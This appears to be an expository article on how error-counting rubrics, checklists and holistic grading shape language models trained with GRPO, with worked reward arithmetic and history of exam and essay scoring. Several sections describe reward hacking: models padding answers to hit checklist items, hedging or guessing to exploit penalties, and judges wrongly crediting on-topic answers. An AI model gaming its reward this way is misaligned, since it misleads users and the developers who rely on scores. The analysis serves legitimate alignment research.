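# What error-counting rubrics and holistic grading teach models trained by reinforcement learning

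## Two ways to grade an answer, and how a grade trains a model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring what it writes. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an answer. A judge, which may be a person or a second language model, grades the answer, and the training procedure changes the policy so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The procedure uses a single number per answer, called the reward. In mathematics or programming, a checking program can supply that number, but no such program exists for an essay or a piece of medical advice, so somebody has to choose how to grade them. Schools have long used both error counting, which deducts marks for each mistake, and holistic grading, which gives one mark for the quality of the whole answer.

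The two methods can rank the same pair of answers differently. Suppose two answers explain why leaves change colour in autumn. Answer A says in two sentences that chlorophyll, the green pigment, breaks down and that yellow pigments present in the leaf all summer become visible. Answer B says the same and adds that the reds come from anthocyanin, a pigment the leaf makes in autumn, that shortening days start the process, and that the tree draws nutrients back out of the leaf before dropping it. But B also misspells chlorophyll once and, in an aside, wrongly attributes the orange of carrots to anthocyanin instead of carotene.

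A grader who starts from ten and takes off a point per mistake gives A ten and B eight. A grader who judges how well each answer explains the matter might give A five and B eight. Neither grader has overlooked anything. The holistic grader may have taken something off for the carrots, but weighed that mistake against an explanation that does far more of what the question asked for. The error counter took off a fixed amount and gave no credit for a good account of the reds, because only mistakes change the score.

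An error counter can deduct more for serious errors, say three points for a false claim and half a point for a misspelling, which would put B further behind. Grading is still holistic when the grader follows written guidance about accuracy and clarity, as long as the final mark is a single judgement and not a sum of marks for the parts.

### What the word "rubric" leaves open

Recent research on training seldom uses either term. The usual word is "rubric", a written list of grading criteria, which can serve either method or neither. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric yields one overall verdict, an analytic one scores a few dimensions separately, and an atomic one consists of small propositions that a judge marks as met or not met. Wolfe observes in *Rubric-Based Rewards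 for RL* that the rubrics in use are usually checklists, often with a weight on each item. For HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, physicians wrote a separate list for each conversation, with some items that add points and others that subtract them.

A checklist can therefore deduct for faults, but it doesn't have to. Suppose a list for the leaf question contains only the five true points that B makes. B then scores five out of five and A scores two, and B loses no points for the carrots. Grading with this list is neither error counting, because no error lowers the score, nor holistic grading, because nobody judges the answer as a whole.

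*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) separates the choice of criteria, which determine what the judge checks, from the choice of aggregation, which determines how the verdicts become a number. Aggregation is usually additive, meaning that the judge rules on each criterion separately and a program sums the weighted results. An answer that misses the most important criterion can then make up the loss by meeting several easy ones. Grouping criteria and giving credit for a group only when the answer meets all of them can reduce this problem.

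A judge can also use a list without adding up scores for its items. In the method that *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole list, with a label such as "essential" or "optional" on each item, and returns a single score from one to ten. The list directs the judge's attention, but no fixed formula turns the items into a score. This method falls between a checklist and holistic grading, closer to holistic grading. For comparison, the paper also uses plain holistic grading, in which the judge sees the prompt and the answer without a list and gives a score from one to ten.

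### What an answer gets wrong and what it leaves out

In the first ranking of the leaf answers, the error counter deducted points for what B got wrong but not for what A left out. B's statement about carrots is an error of commission, something wrong that the answer states. A doesn't mention the reds, and leaving out something the answer needs is an error of omission. If the grader counts both kinds of error, using the same list of five expected points, A loses three points and B loses two, so B ranks above A.

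| How the grader scores | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| From 10, minus one for each false or faulty item | 10 | 8 |
| From 10, minus one for each false or faulty item and each missing point | 7 | 8 |
| One for each expected point mentioned, out of 5 | 2 | 5 |
| One overall mark out of 10 | 5 | 8 |

Deducting a point for each missing item ranks answers in the same order as awarding a point for each item present. A grader who counts omissions as errors is therefore using both a checklist and a fault count, and if the list is long, the checklist may well dominate the grade. As a result, two graders who both say they deduct for errors can reward quite different answers.

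Finding omissions also takes a different kind of work. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) study judges that look for facts missing from clinical notes. They argue that the open question of whether anything is missing gives a judge nothing to check. A judge can point to a false sentence on the page, but can identify a missing one only by comparing the answer with some account of what it needed to include. Their remedy is to list the required facts first and then look for each. They acknowledge that a concise note can legitimately leave out facts from the consultation, so whoever writes the list decides, in effect, how much a good answer has to contain.

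A grader who counts only false or faulty statements avoids that decision, but will find little to mark down in an answer that says little. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes this problem in medical advice. If the reward punishes harmful statements heavily, barely punishes harmful omissions and mildly favours refusal, a model unsure whether to share clinical information does best by refusing. Gringras therefore scores the two harms separately, from 0 to 3 for commission and from 0 to 4 for omission. In one case, a patient with ten days' supply of a sedative left asks how to taper the dose. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the wait for a new one is six weeks, and the family doctor will not prescribe the drug. An answer that recommends only a prompt visit to a psychiatrist contains nothing false, but by Gringras's definitions it would score 3 for omission, because it recommends help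 that the patient has already described as unavailable.

One answer can contain both kinds of error, and *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) then applies both codes. *Beyond Omission* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds for each individual requirement. If a computer user's files have suddenly acquired strange extensions, a good answer tells the user to disconnect the machine from the network and preserve the affected files. Leaving out the network step is an omission. If the answer also recommends repairing the files straight away, it gives advice that can destroy evidence, and a grader who recorded only omissions would miss that error.

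In a rubric, this distinction becomes one between presence and absence criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) say that an answer meets a presence criterion by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and an absence criterion by avoiding something or getting something right. They note that a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should include but can hardly list all the ways it might mislead. An answer that says nothing on a point fails a requirement to state something under the scoring rules of *Beyond Omission*, but it may still satisfy a requirement to avoid something.

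The sign of an item's weight doesn't reliably show whether the item is an absence criterion. Gunjal and colleagues label some items "pitfalls" but word them positively, for example "The response avoids misinformation". These are still absence criteria, even though a clean answer earns the points and a faulty one doesn't.

### From a grade to a changed model

The usual training procedure in this research is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (64 in the original work, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, and 8 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*), and the judge scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. As *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the procedure then raises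 the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A limit keeps each update small. The process repeats with new prompts and the updated policy.

If four answers earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely. The middle two match the average, so they have no direct effect on the model.

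Only differences between scores within the group affect training. An answer with three mistakes is reinforced if the others in its group have five. If the judge gives every answer a seven, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Taking a point off for misinformation has the same effect as withholding a point that every clean answer gets, as long as the gap between the clean answer and the faulty one is the same. *DeepSeekMath* also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread, so three sevens and an eight produce the same advantages as three twos and an eight.

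The feedback is also coarse, because the basic form of GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage. Even if an error counter finds the exact sentence that was false, the update uses only the total, so it treats that sentence the same as the correct ones around it. Over many prompts, the model can learn which habits tend to accompany higher totals. A habit of adding disclaimers could spread merely because the answers that had them also scored well for other reasons.

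Repeated updates can move the policy far from the starting model. The standard safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is subtracted from the training objective and grows when the policy puts high probability on text to which a copy of the starting model, called the reference, gives low probability. This also limits how much a flaw in the grading rule can change the model's writing. A coefficient (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*) sets the penalty's strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the most popular form of restraint as of 2026, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) includes it in the typical objective for training on rubrics. However, *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty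 to encourage exploration, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses none by default.

Training on a grade can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward while moving away from the quality the reward's designers wanted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and distinguishes it from overfitting. A model that overfits has memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas a model that hacks its reward improves at what the judge measures, even on new prompts, but the judge isn't measuring the quality the designers wanted.

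Definitions differ in breadth. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the term only for a policy that learns to cater to the training judge's preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues also use it when the judge follows the rubric faithfully but the rubric omits something important. A stronger judge can refuse credit to an answer that only seems to meet a criterion, but it cannot add a missing criterion. The broader definition is more useful for comparing scoring rules, because the rule itself may be at fault.

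Graders of prose became important to training only recently. The large gains in mathematics and coding came from rewards a program could verify. For open-ended tasks, developers mostly relied on a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences and returns a score without reasons. In 2025 researchers began to use rubrics as rewards for tasks with no checkable answer, at first in areas such as medicine and science. The methods Shan and Shao catalogue already extend to software agents, images and audio. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this extension makes training depend strongly on the quality of the grader.

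### Four behaviours to look for

If a grading rule trains a model to be timid, the model will say or attempt less than it could do well. A short answer doesn't prove timidity, because the model may have had nothing more to offer, so a test has to establish separately what the model can do. Gringras does this by posing the same clinical problem once as a patient and once as a doctor. If only the doctor gets the needed advice, ignorance probably doesn't explain why the patient didn't. Another sign of timidity would be that the model abstains more often, for example by replying "I don't know", on questions it gets right when it has to answer.

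Hedging is wording that expresses doubt or limits a claim. Counting words like "may" and "possibly" measures how much an answer hedges, but not whether the doubt is warranted, which requires checking the claims. If the hedged claims turn out wrong more often than the plain ones, the hedges help readers decide which claims to trust. If both are wrong equally often, the hedges don't help with that, and may be there only because the judge penalizes a hedged mistake less.

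Padding is added material that raises the score without making the answer more useful. One can't identify it by length, since a longer answer may simply be more complete. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes how to test for an incentive to pad before training, by making a small edit to an existing answer, such as naming an item without discussing it, and measuring how much the reward changes. After training, one can compare the checklist score with the verdict of a judge who has never seen the checklist. Padding should raise the checklist score but leave the judge's verdict unchanged or lower it.

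Risk-taking is the hardest of the four to measure. It means attempting something that could fail, such as giving an exact figure where a vague range would have been accepted, or trying an unfamiliar line of argument. In factual writing, more risk-taking should raise the detail level (the number of supported claims in an answer) and lower factual precision (the share of all the answer's claims that evidence supports). In other writing, it might widen the spread of quality among answers to the same prompt. A wild guess at a date and an original argument that does not quite succeed are both risks, and counting errors will not distinguish between them.

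## What each scoring rule pays a model to write

Suppose a model has drafted an answer and could add one more factual claim, which is true with probability p. Whether adding it raises the expected reward (the average over many such cases) depends on the scoring rule, and we can work this out with a little algebra before training a model. Let T be the number of claims already in the answer and F the number of those that are true. Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes.

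### When one more claim pays

Under pure deduction, the judge subtracts c points for each false claim and gives nothing for a true one. Adding a claim that is true with probability p therefore changes the expected score by −c(1 − p), which is negative unless the claim is certain to be true, when it is zero. No claim can raise the score, so an empty answer gets the top score.

A stricter rule gives one point to an answer with no errors and zero to every other answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains models this way, using a judge that compares the whole answer with documents from the web and gives it a one unless it finds a contradiction. If q is the probability that everything already in the answer is true, the expected score is q. Adding a claim that is true with probability p changes the expected score to qp, if the claims are independent. This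 rule also never rewards adding a claim, but the expected loss, q(1 − p), varies. A claim with p = 0.9 lowers the expected score by 0.09 in an answer that is probably error-free (q = 0.9) and by only 0.02 in one that probably isn't (q = 0.2). Long answers tend to score badly under this rule. If each claim is 95% likely to be true, three claims are all true 86% of the time and twenty claims only 36% of the time.

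Factual precision is F/T, the number of true claims divided by the total. Adding a claim with probability p of being true changes the expected precision to (F + p)/(T + 1). This exceeds F/T only if p > F/T, so a new claim raises the expected score only if it is likelier to be true than the average claim already there. An answer with a precision of 0.6 gains from a claim that is 70% likely to be true, and it gains more from an obvious truth that nobody needed. An answer without errors already has a perfect score, so no addition can raise it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that one correct fact earns the same perfect precision as fifty, although the fifty are far harder to produce.

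The paper's own reward is F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F), plus a bonus μ if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model. The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the threshold from F/T to F/(T + 1). For an answer with ten true claims and no false ones, the threshold drops from 1 to 0.91. The logarithmic term rewards detail, though each further true claim adds a little less. If λ were 0.1, this term would lower the threshold for the same answer to about 0.82.

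A judge can also give g points for a true claim and take off c for a false one. The expected change is pg − (1 − p)c, which is positive when

p > c/(g + c).

Suppose a rubric awards g points for each true claim and deducts three times as many for each error. Including a claim then raises a model's expected score only if the claim is more than 75% likely to be true. This threshold rises to 100% if the rubric only deducts points (g = 0), and falls to zero if errors carry no penalty, in which case any guess is worth including. With a threshold in between, a model scores best by leaving out the claims that fall below it and keeping the rest, but it also earns g points for every trivial truth it adds.

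The same arithmetic shows when an exact statement is worth the risk. Suppose a model can give an exact date that is 60% likely to be right or name a season that is 95% likely to be right. If either answer earns one point when right and loses one when wrong, the expected score is 0.2 for the date and 0.9 for the season. In general, the exact statement has the higher expected score only if p₁(g₁ + c) > p₂(g₂ + c), where p is the probability of being right, g is the credit for a right answer, c is the penalty for an error, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the exact and vague statements. In this example, a correct date would have to earn more than about 2.2 points. A rule that gives every true claim the same credit therefore favours vague ones.

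With a presence checklist, the truth of a claim may not affect the score. If the judge only looks for a mention, a claim that has probability m of matching an unmet item worth w points adds mw to the expected score, true or false. If the judge also requires the matching claim to be correct, which has probability p, the gain becomes pmw. This is still positive for any p above zero, because neither false claims nor claims that match no item lower the score.

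*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases changed the additive checklist reward. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding an unwarranted high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. These last two changes are no larger than noise, since paraphrasing alone moved the reward by about one point.

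Those point values take no account of difficulty. A correct triage decision can earn the same as a reminder to drink water, which the model can produce almost every time. Easy criteria can earn less if a group of criteria gets credit only when the answer meets all of them. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the answer meets the first two with independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Meeting the third then adds an expected 0.72 of the group's weight. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, it adds only 0.06, so an easy criterion earns almost nothing when the answer is unlikely to meet the others.

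Holistic grading doesn't assign a fixed number of points to each claim, so adding a claim helps when it improves the judge's impression on average. If a true claim would raise the mark by u and a false one would lower it by v, adding the claim raises the expected mark when its probability of being true is above v/(u + v), as before, but u and v now depend on the judge and on the rest of the answer. An off-topic claim may lower the mark even if it is true, in which case adding it never helps. A false claim may raise the mark if it sounds informative and the judge misses the error. In one example from Chen, Asai and colleagues, correcting a factual error raised an overall judge's mark by only 0.1 on a scale of ten. If a judge always penalized errors that lightly, a model would lose little by guessing.

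### Three answers under every rule

Suppose a group contains three answers to the same prompt. Answer A makes 3 claims, all true, and meets 2 of 10 checklist items. B makes 10 claims, 8 of them true, and meets 6 items. C makes 20 claims, 15 of them true, and meets 9. The table gives each answer's score, and the last column gives its GRPO advantage after division by the standard deviation. The overall marks are invented because no formula produces them.

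| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Advantages of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per false claim | 0 | −2 | −5 | +1.14, +0.16, −1.30 |
| 1 if no claim is false, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.41, −0.71, −0.71 |
| Precision, F/T | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | +1.39, −0.46, −0.93 |
| +1 per true claim, −3 per false claim | 3 | 2 | 0 | +1.07, +0.27, −1.34 |
| +1 per true claim, −1 per false claim | 3 | 6 | 10 | −1.16, −0.12, +1.28 |
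| +1 per checklist item met | 2 | 6 | 9 | −1.28, +0.12, +1.16 |
| One overall mark out of 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 | −1.34, +1.07, +0.27 |

Under pure deduction the average is −2.33, so A is 2.33 above it and C is 2.67 below. Dividing by the standard deviation of 2.05 gives the advantages in the first row. Under the checklist the average is 5.67, so A is 3.67 below it and C is 3.33 above. Deduction makes A, the short, clean answer, more likely and C, the long one, less likely, while the checklist does the opposite about as strongly. Both make B slightly more likely.

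The two rules that both reward true claims and deduct for errors also rank the answers differently. B contains seven more claims than A, five of them true (71%), and C contains ten more than B, seven of them true (70%). If an error deducts as many points as a true claim earns, added claims raise the score when more than 50% of them are true, so the longer answers score higher. If an error deducts three times as many, more than 75% must be true, so the longer answers score lower. Only the overall mark puts B first in this table, and a judge with different preferences could have put A or C first.

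### What comparison within a group changes

Only score differences within a group affect training, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Deducting for errors therefore trains a model the same way whether scores start at 100 or at zero. With a fixed list, awarding points for items present is also equivalent to deducting points for items missing. A, B and C miss 8, 4 and 1 of the ten items, so they score 2, 6 and 9 on the checklist. Starting at 100 and deducting a point per missing item gives 92, 96 and 99. Each score is 90 higher, so the advantages are identical. The same is true of listed faults, so the reward that Mahmoud and colleagues use, which adds a fault's weight when the fault is avoided, has the same training effect as deducting that weight when the fault appears.

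However, the constant must be added once per answer, not once per claim. If we add one point per claim to pure deduction, a true claim earns one point and a false claim earns zero. A, B and C then score 3, 8 and 15, so the rule favors the long answer instead of the short one. This cannot happen on a multiple-choice test, because everyone faces the same number of questions, but in free writing the model decides how many claims to make.

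Whether a rule adds or subtracts points is therefore a poor guide to what it rewards. It matters more whether the judge can deduct points for any sentence the model adds or only for faults listed beforehand. A judge who searches the whole answer for errors makes every additional sentence a risk, while one who checks a fixed list deducts nothing for a false claim outside it. If the rule also penalizes omissions, the model can lose points by stopping early, so adding a relevant claim can be worthwhile even when the model is less than 100% confident in it.

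A floor on the score can also break the equivalence. The checklist formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights, then sets any result below zero to zero. If an answer's faults already outweigh its merits, further listed faults don't lower its score.

If all the answers in a group are free of errors, pure deduction gives them the same score, and the model learns nothing about which one explained the matter better. This happens more often as errors become rarer. The all-or-nothing rule also produces ties among bad answers, since one error and ten errors both score zero. Other coarse rules have the same problem. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each checklist into a single unit, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the groups.

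When scores in a group differ, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the difference. Suppose three answers in a group of four are clean and the fourth loses half a point for a misspelling. The fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, and it would get the same advantage if it instead lost ten points for recommending a dangerous dose. Severity weights affect the advantages only when faulty answers in the group differ in the size or number of their errors. In general, a single faulty answer among n gets an advantage of −√(n − 1), which is −2.65 in a group of eight and −3.87 in a group of sixteen. The rarer an error becomes, the more strongly training penalizes the answer that contains it, which is often the most ambitious one.

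Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The misspelled answer would then get −0.375 and the dangerous one −7.5, so the more severe error would still get the larger penalty.

### The threshold rule in examinations

Examiners faced the same choice with multiple-choice tests, where pupils could earn points by guessing. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, 2023) reviews 258 sources and finds 21 scoring rules, with penalties as high as three points for a wrong answer. In 1920 McCall described the simplest rule, which subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, for questions with two options. Holzinger extended it to questions with more options in 1924.

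Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, derives Holzinger's formula from the assumption that an examinee either knows an answer or picks blindly among C choices. On average each lucky guess then comes with C − 1 unlucky ones. W wrong answers imply W/(C − 1) lucky ones, which the examiner subtracts from the number of right answers, R:

score = R − W/(C − 1).

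With five choices, 25 right and 12 wrong answers give a score of 22. In the terms used above, g is 1 and c is 1/(C − 1), so the threshold is 1/C, the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing therefore neither gains nor loses points on average, but guessing after ruling out a wrong choice gains points on average. In Frary's example, an examinee can rule out one of the four choices on each of fifteen questions. Guessing among the remaining choices gives an expected 5 right and 10 wrong answers, a gain of 1⅔ points over leaving the questions blank. Early instructions told examinees not to guess when unsure, and those who obeyed missed out on marks.

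Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, calls the assumption that examinees either know the answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". An earlier survey, *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* (1952), says the assumption fails because examinees have partial knowledge and differ in their willingness to gamble. These objections apply to using the score as a measure of what somebody knows. They don't change the threshold for answering, which depends only on the probability of being right and the points at stake, although people don't always follow it.

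In 1951 Lindquist described a rule that gives 1/C of a point for a blank and takes nothing off for errors. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score when p exceeds 1/C, the same threshold as before. On a test with a fixed number of questions, rescaling either score and adding a constant gives the other. Free writing has no blanks to count, so a judge cannot credit a model for every claim it leaves out.

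Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, want tests of language models to use the threshold openly. They object to right-or-wrong grading because it gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so that any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that was partial. Under their proposal, each question states a confidence target t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and an error costs t/(1 − t). Answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p > t. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

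India's JEE and NEET entrance examinations and older versions of the American SAT have also penalized wrong answers. What is new is mainly that the question states the penalty. If it doesn't, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold one under others, and neither can tell which applies. Kalai and colleagues also argue for adding confidence targets to the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test for false statements would have little influence by comparison.

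A later version of the proposal, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes results for two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. If only right answers count, o4-mini scores higher. A penalty of only 0.09 of a point per error would reverse the order, because o4-mini's additional attempts were right less than 8% of the time.

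The paper also tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models, which generated two answers and abstained if the answers disagreed. When the question didn't mention scoring, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four. When the question stated the reward for abstaining, the safeguard raised the score at every penalty tested, including zero, where the models had to choose the better answer and could not abstain. Stating the reward did not eliminate overconfidence. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

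This proposal concerns single answers. For a biography or an essay, Kalai and colleagues suggest one could treat any response containing a falsehood as an error, which is the all-or-nothing rule, but they find it more natural to consider the number of errors. Applying the penalty to each false claim accounts for that number, but someone still has to decide how much credit each true claim gets.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids a threshold by making the model state a numerical confidence, s, with its answer. It combines the point for correctness with a Brier score, the squared gap between s and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected Brier score is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², which equals (s − p)² + p(1 − p) and is smallest when s = p. If the judge subtracts this score from the point for correctness,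 an answer with honestly stated confidence has an expected reward of p². A guess with any chance of being right can therefore still earn a positive expected reward, but overstating confidence lowers it.

### Why a trained model may not follow the incentive

These results describe what would raise the reward, but training may not find it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls its version of the argument "not a convergence proof about the optimizer". GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy produces, so if no answer in a group attempts an unusual argument, how the rule would score that argument has no effect. The thresholds also depend on the model being able to distinguish claims that are 95% likely to be right from claims that are 60% likely to be right. A policy without that ability can respond to a penalty only by making fewer claims of every kind, including good ones.

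The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.04, a reward gap of 0.02 changes the odds between two answers by a factor of 1.65, and a gap of 0.5 changes them by a factor of more than 250,000. The penalty therefore weakens the effect of small reward gaps far more than that of large ones. Answers with equal rewards keep their original odds, so a detailed error-free answer need not become less likely relative to a brief one.

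That formula describes an end point that real training may never reach, and GRPO divides by the spread, which changes the effective size of the reward. Under the all-or-nothing rule, coefficients of 0.001 and 0.003 are both so small that the ideal policies would be nearly identical. Yet Chen, Asai and colleagues got very short, uninformative answers at 0.001, while answers at 0.003 kept their detail. With the additive checklist, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a coefficient of 0.04 prevented the damage only by stopping the model from learning much.

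The judge's mistakes also move the thresholds. Suppose that, under the rule that gives one point for a true claim and deducts three for a false one, the judge catches only half the false claims and credits the rest as true. A claim with probability p of being true then gets the point with probability p + (1 − p)/2. This has to exceed 0.75 for the claim to raise the expected score, so the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. If the judge catches only a quarter of the false claims, any claim with some chance of being true raises the expected score. False alarms discourage claims. If the judge wrongly flags one true claim in ten, even a certain claim lowers the expected score under pure deduction and only breaks even at a target of 0.9.

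In practice, judges' mistakes can lean heavily towards giving credit. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with a panel of stronger models on medical checklists. The small model Qwen3-30B-A3B gave credit against the panel's verdict in 37.1% of its decisions and wrongly withheld it in 1.0%. For GPT-5 the figures were 4.4% and 3.0%. About a fifth of the wrong credits they collected during training came from accepting an answer that was merely on the right topic. Some judges are stricter. In the editing test of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming the topic earned nothing unless the answer also named a specific item.

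## What marking errors does to essay scores and to student writers

Calculations about scoring rules are based on a grader who applies the rule exactly and a writer who tries to earn points. Teachers have compared error marking with overall marks for about a century, and their studies show how real graders and students differ from this.

### How overall marks entered large examinations

In the first large comparison, made in Britain around 1934, ten experienced teachers marked 75 school essays by general impression, then marked another 75 of similar quality by giving separate marks for ideas, vocabulary, grammar, spelling and other features (Haswell and Elliot, 2019, *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*). The impression marks were more spread out and less lenient. In 1940 the county of Devon used impression marking in a real examination, averaging the marks of four teachers who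 read each essay quickly. Stephen Wiseman, who later ran the scheme, defended it by saying that when he had marked essays part by part, the one that was obviously best had often failed to come top.

In the United States the main alternative was the multiple-choice test of grammar, mechanics and usage, which candidates could pass without writing a sentence. The College Board's English Composition Test had no 20-minute essay from April 1947 until December 1963, when about 80,000 candidates wrote one. The best-known American support for overall marking then came from a study by Godshalk, Swineford and Coffman (1966), in which each student wrote five essays and five raters read each essay rapidly and marked it on a three-level scale. The combined marks were reliable and added information that the multiple-choice questions had missed. In 1973 Edward White directed an examination of 4,071 students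 for the California State University system. The examination, which other universities took as a model, still included a multiple-choice test alongside two holistically marked essays.

*A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types* (Carr, 2000) summarises White's 1984 defence of holistic marking. White argued that a simple scale saves time, which had made it practical to test writing by having people write. He also thought a single mark was more reliable than a set of marks for separate skills, and saw no agreement on what those skills are. Carr doubts that a single mark is more reliable, because a total of several marks is usually more consistent. A British experiment in 1966 supported White, finding that the pooled impressions of three markers were more reliable than the marks of two examiners who followed an examination board's detailed scheme, but the comparison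 was uneven because the first group had an extra marker.

White also made an argument based on fairness. In 1981, he and Leon Thomas compared the results of 10,719 first-year students. About 11% of the black students scored in the lowest range on a multiple-choice test of standard English, while black students' essay marks came close to a bell curve. A test of standard usage penalizes a dialect on every question, whereas an essay rater can also give credit for what the student says.

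Critics replied that raters had proved only that they agreed with one another. Huot complained in 1990 that researchers had studied the reliability of holistic marks far more than their validity, meaning whether the marks measure good writing. Hamp-Lyons pointed out that even the agreement was limited, since two raters whose marks correlate at 0.70 share only 49% of the variation. In *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, Gardiner (2004) credits Charney (1984) with the objection that raters in a hurry read superficially, and so overvalue surface correctness and undervalue voice and creativity. If so, holistic marks given under time pressure largely reflect a careless count of errors.

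### What an overall mark responds to

A 1979 experiment by Freedman is evidence against that charge. It used 32 student essays, rewritten to be strong or weak in content, organization, mechanics and sentence structure. Writing teachers at Stanford gave each version an overall mark from one to four. Essays with strong content scored 1.06 points higher on average than essays with weak content. The difference was about half a point for mechanics and a quarter of a point for sentence structure, so errors lowered the mark, but only about half as much as weak content did. *Raters' perceptions of rating scales criteria* describes raters who looked at every aspect of an essay but based the overall mark mainly on organization and content.

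Charney's description may fit beginners better. According to *Where Student Teachers Struggle*, novice raters often concentrate on grammar and mechanics and neglect the larger argument, while experienced raters gather more information before they decide. The description may also fit essays by language learners. Carr reports a 1984 study in which five countable features accounted for 84% of the variation in overall marks across three intermediate levels of learners. The five included sentence length and the number of dependent clauses as well as error rates, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of mistakes.

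Length is the strongest correlate of the overall mark. Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, studied 930 essays on two topics from the TOEFL, an English test for applicants to universities. Two raters had given each essay an overall mark from one to six. Other raters marked six traits separately: development, organization, vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and mechanics. Word count correlated with the overall mark at 0.89 on one topic and 0.90 on the other, but with the mechanics mark at only 0.60 and 0.67. Scoring software also counted mechanical errors per word. Accuracy by this count correlated with the overall mark at 0.50, and at 0.30 once the researchers held length constant.

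In a few unusual essays in the same data, length and correctness did not go together. On one topic, a cluster of 14 essays averaged 371 words and a below-average 2.6 out of 5 for mechanics, but 5.2 out of 6 overall. Another cluster of 18 essays averaged 131 words and 3.9 for mechanics, well above average, but only 2.8 overall. The long, faulty essays also got much better marks for development and vocabulary. Like the holistic grader in the autumn leaves example, the raters preferred fuller answers despite their mistakes.

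These correlations don't prove that adding words raises a mark. Candidates had 30 minutes, and somebody who can write 371 words of a foreign language in that time probably knows it better than somebody who writes 131. The sample also deliberately covered the whole range of ability, which makes any correlation larger. Among 22 Stanford students, whose abilities varied less, Nold and Freedman found that length was still the best single predictor of overall marks, but it explained 20% of the variation, compared with about 80% for a correlation of 0.9.

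Where errors appear in an essay matters too. Gardiner took 20 essays from a writing test that Georgia's public universities required of their students and made two versions of each, adding the same kinds and numbers of errors to both. One version had sixteen added errors in the first half and three in the second, and the other had the reverse. Copyists wrote out all 40 by hand, and Gardiner mixed them in with the other essays at a real marking session in 1998 without the raters' knowledge. Three raters marked each essay on a four-point scale.

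Essays with most of their errors early averaged 1.87, and those with most of their errors late averaged 2.15. A grader who read to the end and only counted errors would have scored both versions the same. The gap was mainly in the higher marks. The late-error versions received threes or fours for 17 of their 60 marks, compared with five of 60 for the early-error versions. The same number of essays passed in each version, 16 of 20.

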